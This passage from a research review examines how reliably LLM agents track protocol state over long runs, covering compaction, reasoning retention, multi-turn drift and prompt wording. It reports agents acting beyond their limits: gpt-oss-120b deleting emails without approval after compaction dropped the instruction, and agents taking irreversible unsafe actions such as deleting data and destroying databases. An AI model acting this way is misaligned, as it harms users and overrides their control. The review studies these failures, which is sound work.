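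To locate the computation, the researchers replaced the activity of individual components with activity recorded on a different input and measured how the answer changed. The feed-forward neurons in the last few layers mattered most. Each of the 60 states can be reached from 60 combinations of previous state and event, and groups of late neurons responded only to the combinations that led to a particular state. Inputs that led to the same state activated nearly the same neurons, with little overlap between states. The researchers could assign 90% of the last layer's neurons to a state, although their threshold for a match was lenient and only about 15% matched perfectly. This suggests that the network had learned something close to Viriyasuthee's table.

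Introducing an error into an older written state made almost no difference, because the model relied on the latest one, but an error in the latest state cut accuracy on the next state to 1.7%, about the same as guessing among 60 states. Including such errors in training raised accuracy to 89.6%, apparently because the model learned to recover the correct state from its own internal activity at the previous step. The booking protocol is more forgiving than these tasks because different states can lead to the same next state, which never happens in the tasks.

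Greater length was a bigger problem. The table shows accuracy for models trained on sequences of up to 20 events.

| Number of events | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with chain of thought | 99% | 98% | 87% | 53% | 24% | 9% | 0% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The transition table is the same at step 25 as at step 5, so the analysis by Huang and colleagues points to attention as the likely cause of the failures, because the model has to find the 25th event in a list longer than any it has seen. Writing the state as each event arrives should make this easier, since the event the model needs is always the newest one. The models were tiny and trained only on this task, so the lengths at which they failed don't indicate where current commercial models would fail.

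### 196 dependent tool calls

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested a general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, on a much longer procedure by having it compute MD5 through tool calls. The model is an open-weight OpenAI release from 2025 that uses only about 5.5 billion parameters per token. MD5 is a standard algorithm that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint, or digest. It keeps four 32-bit words and updates them in 64 rounds.

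Each round takes three calls: one looks up constants, one computes a function of three of the words, and one mixes the result into a new word. The model then has to shift the words itself, adding the new one and dropping the oldest. A run has 64 rounds, plus two calls to set up and two to finish, which makes 196 calls. The tools do all the arithmetic exactly, and the rules leave nothing to interpret. The model only has to choose the right next call and copy the right numbers into it, but a single wrong digit makes the digest wrong. The researchers avoided well-known inputs, whose digests the model might have memorised.

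They ran the same model through two hosting providers.

| Provider | Correct digest | Wrong digest | No digest | Correct, of completed runs | Correct, of all logged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 21 | 13 | 71 | 21 of 34 (62%) | 21 of 105 (20%) |
| Groq | 0 | 2 | 71 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 73 |

The 62% that Pai and Xian report is too high, because a run that loops or stops early also fails to follow the procedure. But 20% is too low, because the 71 Fireworks sessions without a digest include some development runs that the researchers aborted. The success rate for genuine attempts lies between the two, which would correspond to an accuracy of 99.2% to 99.8% per call if errors were independent. That is impressive for a small model with a short prompt, but far too low for a company that needs every run to be right.

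The most common error was shifting the four words incorrectly. Some runs also dropped or repeated a call. In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the tools and computed each operation three times, with a majority vote deciding the result. Runs in which the first model had mixed up the words still failed even when the researchers corrected all of the second copy's arithmetic. Keeping track of the state was therefore harder than the arithmetic.

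Seven long runs jumped from round 39 straight to round 48, skipping the second half of the third block of sixteen. A couple of runs also skipped rounds 24 to 31, the second half of the second block. The model seems to have treated a half-finished block as complete. Pai and Xian point out that no successful run contained the skip, which is expected because a run without those eight rounds has practically no chance of producing the right digest. The pattern shows that not all errors are random, so repeating a run may reproduce an error instead of averaging it out.

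### Keeping or discarding earlier reasoning

Pai and Xian found that success depended most on whether the software returned the model's reasoning to it at the next call. The model gpt-oss-120b writes its reasoning in a separate channel from its visible answers, and some hosting software drops that channel or rejects requests that include it. When the reasoning was not returned, runs usually collapsed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same text into the visible part of the model's messages did not help.

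The model likely behaved erratically because training had taught it to continue from reasoning in that particular place, and the reasoning was missing. Loss of information is an unlikely explanation, because after the first few rounds the four words are the results of the last four mixing calls, which stay in the transcript as tool output.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) separated the benefit of generating reasoning before an action from the benefit of being able to reread earlier reasoning. Their agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. It occasionally received a message that a file's lock had been toggled, without the new value, so each lock worked like the light switch in the parity problem. The agent could always see the full list of events. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, tried to move or delete a locked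 file, as a share of its attempts on files still waiting to be archived.

| Length of episode | No reasoning | Fresh reasoning at each step, then discarded | Fresh reasoning at each step, all kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 turns | 22.8% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 16 turns | 28.5% | 4.6% | 1.7% |

Nearly all the improvement came from reasoning again before each action. Keeping the old reasoning made no clear difference in short episodes but cut the remaining violations by more than half in longer ones, where the model had more events to work through again.

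The value of old reasoning also varies greatly between models. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models tool-calling tasks with two to eight user turns and deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns. Task success fell by 51.3 percentage points for one model and rose by 3.9 for another. Size did not explain the difference, since the 32-billion-parameter models alone covered almost the whole range.

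Other results are just as mixed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning improved results by about 2% to 5% on similar tasks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes particularly large gains in web research and software engineering for a model designed to carry its reasoning forward. But in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash's average scores fell on three of four conversational tasks when its reasoning was kept.

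Li and colleagues never deleted reasoning from the current turn, because providers reject requests that leave it out. This may partly explain why the MD5 runs collapsed so completely, since all 196 calls belonged to a single turn. A booking conversation has many turns, and the agent may have concluded that the customer had confirmed while reasoning in an earlier one. Providers handle reasoning from earlier turns differently. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's servers remove it by default and DeepSeek advises developers to discard it, while OpenAI recommends keeping it and Google warns that results get worse without it. The same prompt can therefore produce different behaviour after a change of provider. A developer can reduce this risk by having the agent write the protocol state in its visible reply or through a tool, although the MD5 result suggests that a visible copy does not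 always fully replace the reasoning.

### When the written state is wrong

A written state can lead to errors once it is out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi took cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and they then announced a toggle that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with only 10 when the researchers removed the notes. With the notes in place, fresh reasoning reduced the 31 errors to 21, still more than a quarter of the cases. In all 21, the same file had already been toggled earlier, and the model may have confused the new announcement with the old one. In a rerun, numbering the announcements cut the unsafe moves from 26 to 13. Developers can easily add such numbers to an agent's event log.

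The agent may also misread the event itself. Suppose the customer replies "yes, but not that one" and the model records an explicit yes. It writes C, and every later step follows correctly from the wrong state. If the model relies on its note instead of rereading the conversation before making the change, it loses a chance to notice the customer's objection. Writing the state down solves the problem of combining many events, but it leaves the labelling function as unreliable as before. The MD5 and lock experiments don't measure this source of error, because software reported every event in a fixed format.

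### When a summary replaces the conversation

Long conversations create another risk. When the text approaches the context limit, many agents use compaction, in which a model replaces the history with a summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now routine in long tasks, and Anthropic recommends triggering it at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads, long before the context is full.

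Compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary, can remove a protocol's rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three rules against cheating in the first user message. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, even though the agents were instructed to keep lasting constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but about 36% of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, the category that covers most protocol rules.

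Losing a rule can change what an agent does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, it deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it did so in 30 of 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction still left 13 such sessions. Extracting such constraints separately and attaching them to the summary preserved more than 90% of them in the main tests, whereas the summaries alone had kept 17%.

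A protocol in the developer's instructions is safer than the protocol state, because agent software commonly puts those instructions back next to the summary, as it did in the experiments of Salle and colleagues. The state, such as whether the customer passed the identity check and whether the last yes is still valid, may appear only in the conversation, so it is lost if the summary omits it.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured how well summaries preserve this kind of information. The researchers chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts, stopped a successful run partway, and replaced its history with a summary a tenth as long. The agent finished an average of 56.7% of the tasks with summaries from twelve recent models, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5. Some failures may have another cause, because the agent could take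 only as many further actions as the original run had needed. But the researchers also found summaries that distorted the state, for example by presenting tentative evidence as settled. In a booking conversation, the same kind of error could turn a proposed change into a confirmed one.

The damage from compaction depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, where findings existed only in the conversation, success fell from 53% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 35% when it came at three quarters. In programming, success rose from 64% to 86% over the same interval, partly because the agent could reread its finished work in the files. An airline can likewise store the result of the identity check and the current confirmation in its booking system, where no summary can alter them. The stored confirmation will still be wrong if the model misread the customer's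 answer.

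## How reliability falls as the run gets longer

Models make more mistakes as a run gets longer, even if no summary ever replaces the conversation. A run can be longer in four ways. The customer may make fifteen changes instead of two, which gives the model more steps to get right. The identity check may be three hundred messages back. The company may add rules until twenty apply at once. Or the conversation may fill up with text irrelevant to the rules, such as long search results.

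In real conversations all four tend to grow together, so researchers build artificial tasks to separate them. Samiei et al. and Sinha et al. vary the number of steps. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) has models judge finished traces and varies the gap, the number of rules and the number of distracting details. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) has a small model keep a ledger for 400 steps, with and without irrelevant text. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) spreads a single request over several messages. These tasks separate the four only partly, as the last column shows.

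| Experiment | Published | What the researchers increased | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samiei and colleagues | Nov 2025 | steps | length of the conversation |
| Sinha and colleagues | Sept 2025 | steps | length of the conversation and the model's own errors, which a second test separates |
| Alamdari and colleagues, first test | June 2026 | gap, from 1 to 1,000 steps | length of the trace |
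| Alamdari and colleagues, second test | June 2026 | rules, from 1 to 20 | the gap, for complex rules only |
| Alamdari and colleagues, third test | June 2026 | details in each step | length of the trace in words |
| Serval, recall | Oct 2026 | gap, from 5 to 300 steps | position in the run |
| Serval, added text | Oct 2026 | irrelevant text | very little |
| Laban and Hayashi | May 2025 | messages per request | the model's own premature answers |

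### More steps

In the automaton study, the model received one input per turn, named the new state, and could read its earlier answers. On an automaton with 4 states and 5 inputs, close in size to the booking protocol, larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but even the best, Qwen3-235b, had a task accuracy of about 50%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had about 50% task accuracy after 50 steps on the automaton with 2 states and 40 inputs. If its errors were independent, it would have applied the right rule at about 98.6% of steps and still failed half of its runs.

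Samiei and colleagues attribute the errors to the forty similar lines that begin with each state, not to poor memory, since the model made no errors when it had 40 states to remember but only 2 inputs. But the number of similar lines does not fully explain the difference. Each line has the form "From cat, on action red, go to desk". In the automaton with 40 inputs, "red" is the input in only two lines, so a model that searched by input first would have only two lines to choose between. The explanation works only if models search by state first, perhaps because the state comes first in the line. Researchers could test this by putting the input first. If the explanation is right, it matters for customer service, where policies often have few states and dozens of possible tool calls.

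Accuracy collapsed when each turn contained two inputs and the model had to give only the final state, which meant working out the intermediate state without writing it down. Letting the model reason first restored much of the accuracy but used extra tokens. Customers can easily cause two events with one message, for example by giving their email address and agreeing to a change. The booking protocol leads to C if the customer passes the identity check and then says yes, but only to V if the yes comes first.

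A model can also copy an event wrongly before it applies any rule. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a transformer trained to predict how programs run on sequences of swaps among five objects. The model wrote out each swap and the resulting arrangement, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When the researchers supplied the correct swap at every step, accuracy was still 90% at 128 steps. The model could update the arrangement well but had sometimes written down a swap that was not in the input.

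Samiei and colleagues used models from 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. The 50% figures are probably out of date, since the StateBench results from September 2026 suggest that current models handle simple updates much better.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula pⁿ holds only if a model is as accurate at step 100 as at step 1. Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

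Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have done so in 86% of them.

The growing text or the models' own earlier mistakes could have caused the drop in accuracy per turn. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the worse even these models did.

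Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. The models were making new mistakes, not just carrying a wrong total forward, because turn accuracy counts an addition as correct even if it starts from a wrong total. One likely cause is that training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a transcript full of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

Reasoning models did not show this effect in the test. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3 was as accurate at turn 100 when all its earlier answers were wrong as when they were correct. Its reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why they did no harm. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may also have weakened the tendency to continue the pattern of earlier answers. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

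Two other remedies had drawbacks. Asking models to check their previous total before each addition helped some of them at first, but the checks filled up the context and contained errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well because the task requires only the latest total. An airline using this method would have to store the protocol state somewhere else, since the identity check would soon drop out of the context.

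Reasoning also let models do far more within one reply. The researchers tested 2025 models to find the longest list of numbers each could add with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which answered without reasoning, could not add more than six.

Self-conditioning may affect agents too. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% resembled it, with the agent repeating an earlier mistake until the run failed. These are rough judgements made by hand, but they suggest that an agent that has changed a booking without the user's approval might be more likely to do so again, because its transcript now contains an example. None of these experiments measured rule-breaking directly.

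### Larger gaps

The traces in the tests by Alamdari and colleagues consist of random observations, such as a red oval next to a deer. The model receives a whole trace and outputs whether it satisfies a rule. Half of the traces do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Because the observations are unrelated, the model can't use knowledge of the world to predict the next one, as it could predict a payment after an invoice.

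The simple rule says that A must happen at some point and B at some later point. In linear temporal logic this is

> ◇(A ∧ ○◇B)

where ◇ means "now or at some later step" and ○ means "at the next step". Smaller models began to slip when A and B were about ten steps apart, and with larger gaps they fell almost to chance. Frontier models remained accurate.

The complex rule accepts any of sixteen sequences of events, which branch like a tree and all end with the same event. On this rule, the frontier models also got worse as the gap grew, and the smaller models performed close to chance. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the strongest. The prompt asked for a one-word verdict, so models without built-in reasoning had to judge the trace in a single pass.

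Both rules are r-trivial, the easiest of the four levels of protocol, because an event still counts no matter what happens after it. The model is less accurate on the complex rule because it has to follow many half-finished sequences at once, not because of counters or permutations.

The simple rule is also easier to follow than the booking protocol, where a customer's confirmation can expire. High accuracy at a gap of 1,000 steps is good evidence that a frontier model can remember an identity check, but weaker evidence that it can track whether a confirmation is still valid.

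Models also tend to judge real agent runs less accurately when the runs are longer. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to mark each step of an agent's run as right or wrong. On the longest quarter of the runs, their accuracy was 4 to 13 percentage points lower, and their success at finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower. Gemini's results were fairly stable with its thinking mode on but not with it off.

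#### Remembering an event from 300 steps ago

Serval measured the gap in a model that carried out a task itself. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, received one record at a time and had to number it, copy its code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, the model had to report a duplicate. Detecting duplicates is similar to recalling whether a customer has already passed the identity check, but the model has to remember hundreds of codes instead of one event.

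The table shows how often the model missed a duplicate in the second half of the run, on one of the two machines Serval used.

| Steps since the code first appeared | Missed duplicates |
|---|---|
| 5 or 40 | 4 of 100 |
| 150 | 20 of 80 |
| 300 | 8 of 80 |

Long gaps caused the model to miss more duplicates, though the longest gap did not cause the most misses. At short gaps, the model missed no more duplicates late in the run than early on, so the run's length alone does not explain the misses.

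The model also began to report duplicates that did not exist, once among 3,860 new codes in the first half of the runs and 39 times among 3,740 in the second half. This is the more dangerous error in a protocol, because repeating a completed identity check only annoys the customer, while treating a missing check as complete can let a stranger change the booking. Late in the run, the larger Qwen3-14B had about one eighth the error rate of the 8B model, and Qwen3-32B had about one twenty-eighth.

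### More rules at once

Alamdari and colleagues also gave models between 1 and 20 rules to check against the same trace. In the tests with simple rules, they kept the trace at 500 steps and the gap at ten, so only the number of rules changed. Smaller models became noticeably less accurate as the number of rules grew.

With complex rules, the frontier models declined too, but this result is harder to interpret because the gap also changed. It averaged about 23 steps with one rule, 117 with five, 91 with ten and 40 with twenty. Some of the decline between one and five rules may therefore come from the larger gap. The gap shrank beyond five rules, so it can't explain any further decline.

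The rules in this test were independent, but a company's rules often interact, as when a refund cancels an earlier confirmation. A model then has to work out which rules an event affects before it can apply them, so interacting rules are probably harder to follow than the same number of independent ones.

### More irrelevant text

In the third test by Alamdari and colleagues, each step described several numbered entities, and the rule concerned only one or two of them. The results followed the same pattern, with frontier models ignoring the other entities when the rule was simple but not when it was complex.

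Serval found that a small amount of irrelevant text can make a model fail a task it otherwise performs perfectly. Qwen3-8B had to number records by adding one to the last number it had written, and without the irrelevant text it numbered 8,000 records without error. Serval then placed a block of unrelated prose before each new record and removed it afterwards, so that the prose never accumulated. At step 100 this made the prompt only about 14% longer, but the numbering failed in all 20 runs, even though the model's copying and addition changed little.

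Text meant to help the model could do the same damage. When Serval listed all the codes seen so far before each record, the model missed fewer duplicates but lost count in every run. Repeating the instructions before each record was worse. In all eight runs on the main machine, the model made an error about duplicates within the first 25 steps, and in six it also lost count. Eight runs is a small sample, but a developer who repeats the rules to an agent should test whether this helps.

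Once the count was wrong, it stayed wrong. In another experiment, Serval secretly added ten to one of the model's answers, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the false number. When it was reminded of the correct number before each message, it returned to the right count within two steps. Reminders also helped when the conversation included irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none with them. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable and had no effect in 5 of 15 runs.

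These experiments used one small model without reasoning, and the reminders came from software that already had the right answer. A stronger model may fail less easily, but it still has trouble with long tasks. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on command-line tasks from 83.1% to 92.1% with software that stores the task's state and checks each transition. The software also supplied written procedures, so better state tracking explains only part of the gain.

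#### One request spread over several messages

Models also do worse when a task is spread over several turns of conversation. Laban and Hayashi took tasks that models could solve from a single message and revealed the details one at a time. In a maths problem about making snowballs, for example, the fact that some of them melt might come last. The scores of 15 models fell by an average of 39%. When the researchers put the same fragments into one message as a list, the models did almost as well as with the original message, so the rewording did not cause the drop.

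The models' consistency fell more than their ability. Scores in their best runs fell by 16% on average, while the difference between their best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled. They tended to answer before they had all the details, fill in the rest with assumptions, and rely on those answers later. In a follow-up test of two models, splitting a request into just two messages was enough to make them less consistent.

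The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better. This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning prevents self-conditioning, but the tasks differ. In the running-total task, the model has everything it needs at each turn and can ignore its earlier answers. Here, it has to distinguish what the customer said from what it assumed. Reasoning models wrote longer replies, which contained more assumptions for them to confuse with the customer's words.

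There is some disagreement about why models do worse in multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misunderstand what users want rather than lack the ability to do the task. Training seems to help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) again found drops of at least 31% before training, but its training method closed 75% to 100% of the gap. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on conversations chosen for their difficulty. Its results suggest that a model's flawed replies do harm as long as they remain visible to it, separately from any harm caused by splitting the request across turns.

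None of these studies tested protocols. A model usually receives a protocol's rules in full at the start, but the facts that the rules depend on arrive piece by piece. For example, an agent could assume early on which flight the customer wants to change, then later treat that assumption as something the customer confirmed.

### Why pⁿ can be wrong in both directions

If errors cluster, the formula underestimates how many runs are flawless. Suppose a model has a turn accuracy of 99% over many 50-step runs, which is an average of half an error per run. If the errors are independent, 61% of runs are flawless. If they always come in groups of five within a single run, 90% of runs are flawless and the other 10% contain five errors each.

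Real errors cluster in time and at particular steps. *World Model Science* (2026) reports that agents' mistakes about their surroundings are correlated in time and sometimes set off long cascades. *LEAD* (2026) found that a few hard steps account for most errors in long puzzles, and the skipped rounds in the MD5 runs of Pai and Xian follow the same pattern. An agent may therefore complete a long conversation easily when no hard step comes up, but a single hard step may make it fail repeatedly at the same point.

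#### Does the risk fall as a run goes on?

An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing at the next moment, given that it has succeeded so far. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that this rate is constant, so an agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Ord measured a task's length by how long a human would need to do it.

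Ord has since changed position. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord now thinks that the rate probably declines as a task goes on. Later analyses fitted success rates with the curve

> S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale and κ = 1 gives a constant hazard rate. For leading models, the fits gave a κ between 0.6 and 0.9, which means a falling rate.

For a given half-life, a falling failure rate puts more of the failures at the start of the run. If an agent succeeds at half of all ten-hour tasks, it is 99% reliable on tasks of up to about nine minutes when the failure rate is constant (κ = 1), but only on tasks of up to about 31 seconds when κ = 0.6. A company that needs very high reliability therefore can't work out from the half-life alone how long its tasks can be.

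The fall in the hazard rate might also be an artifact of mixing easy and hard tasks. Agents fail early on the hard tasks, so the runs that last longer are mostly on easy ones. The average hazard rate then falls even if it is constant within every task. Running the same task many times can separate the two explanations, which a single success curve can't do.

#### Mistakes that a model can correct

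The formula also omits recovery, although a model can correct a wrong belief about the state before acting on it. Suppose a conversation has 50 steps and the model changes the booking at steps 25 and 50. At each step, a model with a correct belief about the state has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If its belief is wrong when it makes a change, it breaks the protocol. The table shows how reliability depends on the chance that the model corrects a wrong belief at each later step.

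| Chance of correction per step | Conversations without any error about the state | Conversations without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 61% |
| 5% | 61% | 75% |
| 50% | 61% | 96% |

Task accuracy is the same in all three cases, but the share of conversations with a breach ranges from 39% to 4%. The example slightly overstates these shares, because some wrong beliefs only make the agent ask for approval it already has.

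The row that applies depends on the protocol. A confirmation that lapses is close to the last row, since the customer's next message usually resets it. The rule that every third change goes to audit is close to the first row, because the model in Serval's experiment never corrected a false count without a reminder.

Models do not reliably correct other mistakes either. *ReflectPO* (2026) found errors in 96% of Qwen3-8B's runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and the model had limited success recovering from them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long agent tasks, concludes that asking a model to correct its reasoning without outside feedback does not reliably help and can make the answer worse. A model gets such feedback when a tool rejects an invalid request, but not from a booking system that accepts every change.

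Even an agent that corrects itself perfectly after a breach may be unable to undo the damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified the unsafe actions that agents took during long tasks and judged 75% of them irreversible. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. In 97% of cases, the agent had not acknowledged any risk before it acted.

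## How the wording of a protocol affects whether it is followed

In the automaton puzzles of Samiei and colleagues, the prompt listed every transition on its own line, so models never had to guess the rules. Company policies are rarely that detailed. Companies usually write them for human staff, who can fill gaps from experience. Two policies can therefore describe the same automaton and still lead an agent to behave differently.

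### What prose leaves open

The table for the booking protocol has a cell for every combination of state and event. The two-sentence version doesn't name any states, so the model has to infer them. It also leaves out events that its author didn't think of. Suppose the agent has a valid yes and requests the change, but the airline's software returns an error. The two sentences don't settle whether the agent may try again without getting a new yes. Someone drawing the automaton would have to add the failed request as an event and choose a next state for it.

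Exceptions add more states to track. If the agent may skip the confirmation when the airline itself has cancelled the flight, the model must also track cancellations. The exception may appear pages away from the rule it changes.

Clauses can also overlap. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Texas clinic's registration procedure. Step 4 is to verify a patient's insurance three to seven days before the appointment, with a note that this "may be done again at the time of appointment". Step 6 requires staff to verify insurance before check-in. Neither step specifies how to verify it, or whether the check in step 4 also satisfies step 6.

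Some terms in a protocol need interpretation. Nandi and colleagues contrast an instruction to calculate a smoking risk index "using preferred methodology" with one that lists the permitted values. Requiring an "explicit yes" is clearer than "preferred methodology", but the agent must still decide whether "sure, whatever" counts. Unlike a clerk, who can ask a colleague when unsure, a model usually guesses, and two models may guess differently.

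### One protocol at four levels of detail

Jin (2025), in *FASTRIC*, tested how much detail a model needs to follow a protocol. The protocol tested is for a kindergarten maths tutor and has three states: choosing a difficulty, easy problems and hard problems. In both problem states, the tutor asks a question, evaluates the answer, then asks whether the student wants MORE at the same level or a CHANGE of level.

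Every run used the same script of 21 turns, 11 by the tutor and 10 by the student. The student chooses EASY, answers a question, types "more", answers again, types "change", and gets a hard problem wrong. The student then types "yes" and "what", which are not valid commands, so the tutor should repeat the options after each. Finally, the student types "change" again and answers correctly.

Jin wrote four prompts for this protocol and ran each one 20 times on each of three models, for 240 runs in total. The score is the number of turns before the first violation, divided by 21, so it differs from both turn accuracy and task accuracy. The student's turns count as correct, so a tutor that fails at turn 7 still scores 6/21, or 0.29. The table gives the mean score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

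| Level | What the prompt adds | DeepSeek-V3.2 | ChatGPT-5 | Phi4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the order of the questions only | 0.67 (0.16) | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.59 (0.16) |
| 2 | how to evaluate answers, and what MORE and CHANGE do | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.32 (0.27) |
| 3 | separate steps for easy and hard problems | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.16) | 0.52 (0.28) |
| 4 | exact wording, instructions to wait, and a rule for invalid commands | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.39 (0.26) | 0.75 (0.36) |

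The low scores at level 1 are partly due to how the test was graded. Jin used the same automaton to grade all four prompts, but the level 1 prompt has no instruction to evaluate an answer or about what to do after "change". Many models asked "Do you want to switch to HARD?", which counts as a violation, although a confirmation question like this might be welcome in other uses, such as an airline's.

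The comparison between levels 2 and 3 is the best evidence for giving each state its own name and instructions. The two prompts have nearly the same content, but level 3 splits one shared step into separate steps for easy and hard problems. ChatGPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.90. Phi4, a small model (14.7 billion parameters), also improved, though its scores varied widely. DeepSeek had no room to improve.

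Only level 4 tells the tutor what to do about an invalid command. At levels 2 and 3, DeepSeek always guessed what Jin intended and repeated the options after "yes". Some other runs treated "yes" as MORE, which is reasonable if the tutor has just asked whether the student wants more. ChatGPT-5's mean and standard deviation at level 3 exactly match those of 14 perfect runs and 6 runs that failed at "yes". If so, its task accuracy was 70%, considerably less impressive than its mean of 0.90.

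#### Why ChatGPT-5 did worse with the most detailed prompt

At level 4, ChatGPT-5 rejected "more" because the prompt specified "MORE". The prompts at levels 2 and 3 also print the commands in capitals, but the level 4 prompt adds instructions for the tutor to treat any command other than "MORE" or "CHANGE" as invalid, to respond to invalid commands by repeating the valid options, and to follow the workflow exactly.

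The student's first command, EASY, is in capitals, so the problem first arises at turn 6, when the student types "more". A run that fails there scores 0.29. Seventeen such runs and three perfect ones would give exactly the mean and standard deviation in the table, so this disagreement about capitals may explain every failure at level 4.

Whether these were failures is debatable. Read literally, the prompt makes "more" invalid, so the model did what the prompt required. But if the capitals are only emphasis, as they would be in ordinary English, a child who types "more" has given the command. The two readings differ on the labelling function, which decides whether a message counts as the event MORE. Jin's most detailed prompt specified what happens after each event but not how to recognise one. None of the four prompts includes a phrase such as "in capitals or lower case", which would have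 settled the matter.

The score also counts cautious and risky errors equally. If a tutor rejects "more", it asks again and the student can retype the command, but if it accepts "yes" in place of MORE, it moves on without a valid command. In a booking conversation, the first error would delay the customer by a few seconds, while the second could change a flight.

Jin concludes that the best level of detail depends on a model's capacity, but three models are too few to establish this, especially since they also differ in maker and software, and only ChatGPT-5 reasoned before answering. The experiment covers one small protocol and one script, and Jin scored the runs by hand. Jin used the public chat websites for DeepSeek and ChatGPT-5, where the companies may add their own instructions. DeepSeek's 60 runs at levels 2 to 4 were all perfect, but a model that fails about 5% of runs could produce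 the same result. Still, the most detailed prompt was the best for Phi4 and the worst for ChatGPT-5, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

### The same rule as an order, a condition or a prohibition

A larger experiment on more recent models changed only the form of a single sentence. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one rule to the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. The rule required a short comment, "# @tracked", under the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. They wrote it in four ways:

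- as an order ("Add the comment…")
- as the same order with a reason
- as a condition ("If you add or modify a Python function…")
- as a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without…")

Each agent worked on 86 programming tasks, three times per version. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent touched had the comment.

| Model | Order | Order with reason | Condition | Prohibition |
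|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

In all three cases where the wording made a clear difference, agents followed the rule less often when it was worded as a condition than as either kind of order. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a condition is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether its own action meets it. Giving a reason made gpt-oss-120b follow the rule more often and Claude Sonnet 5 less often, and made no difference to Claude Opus 5.

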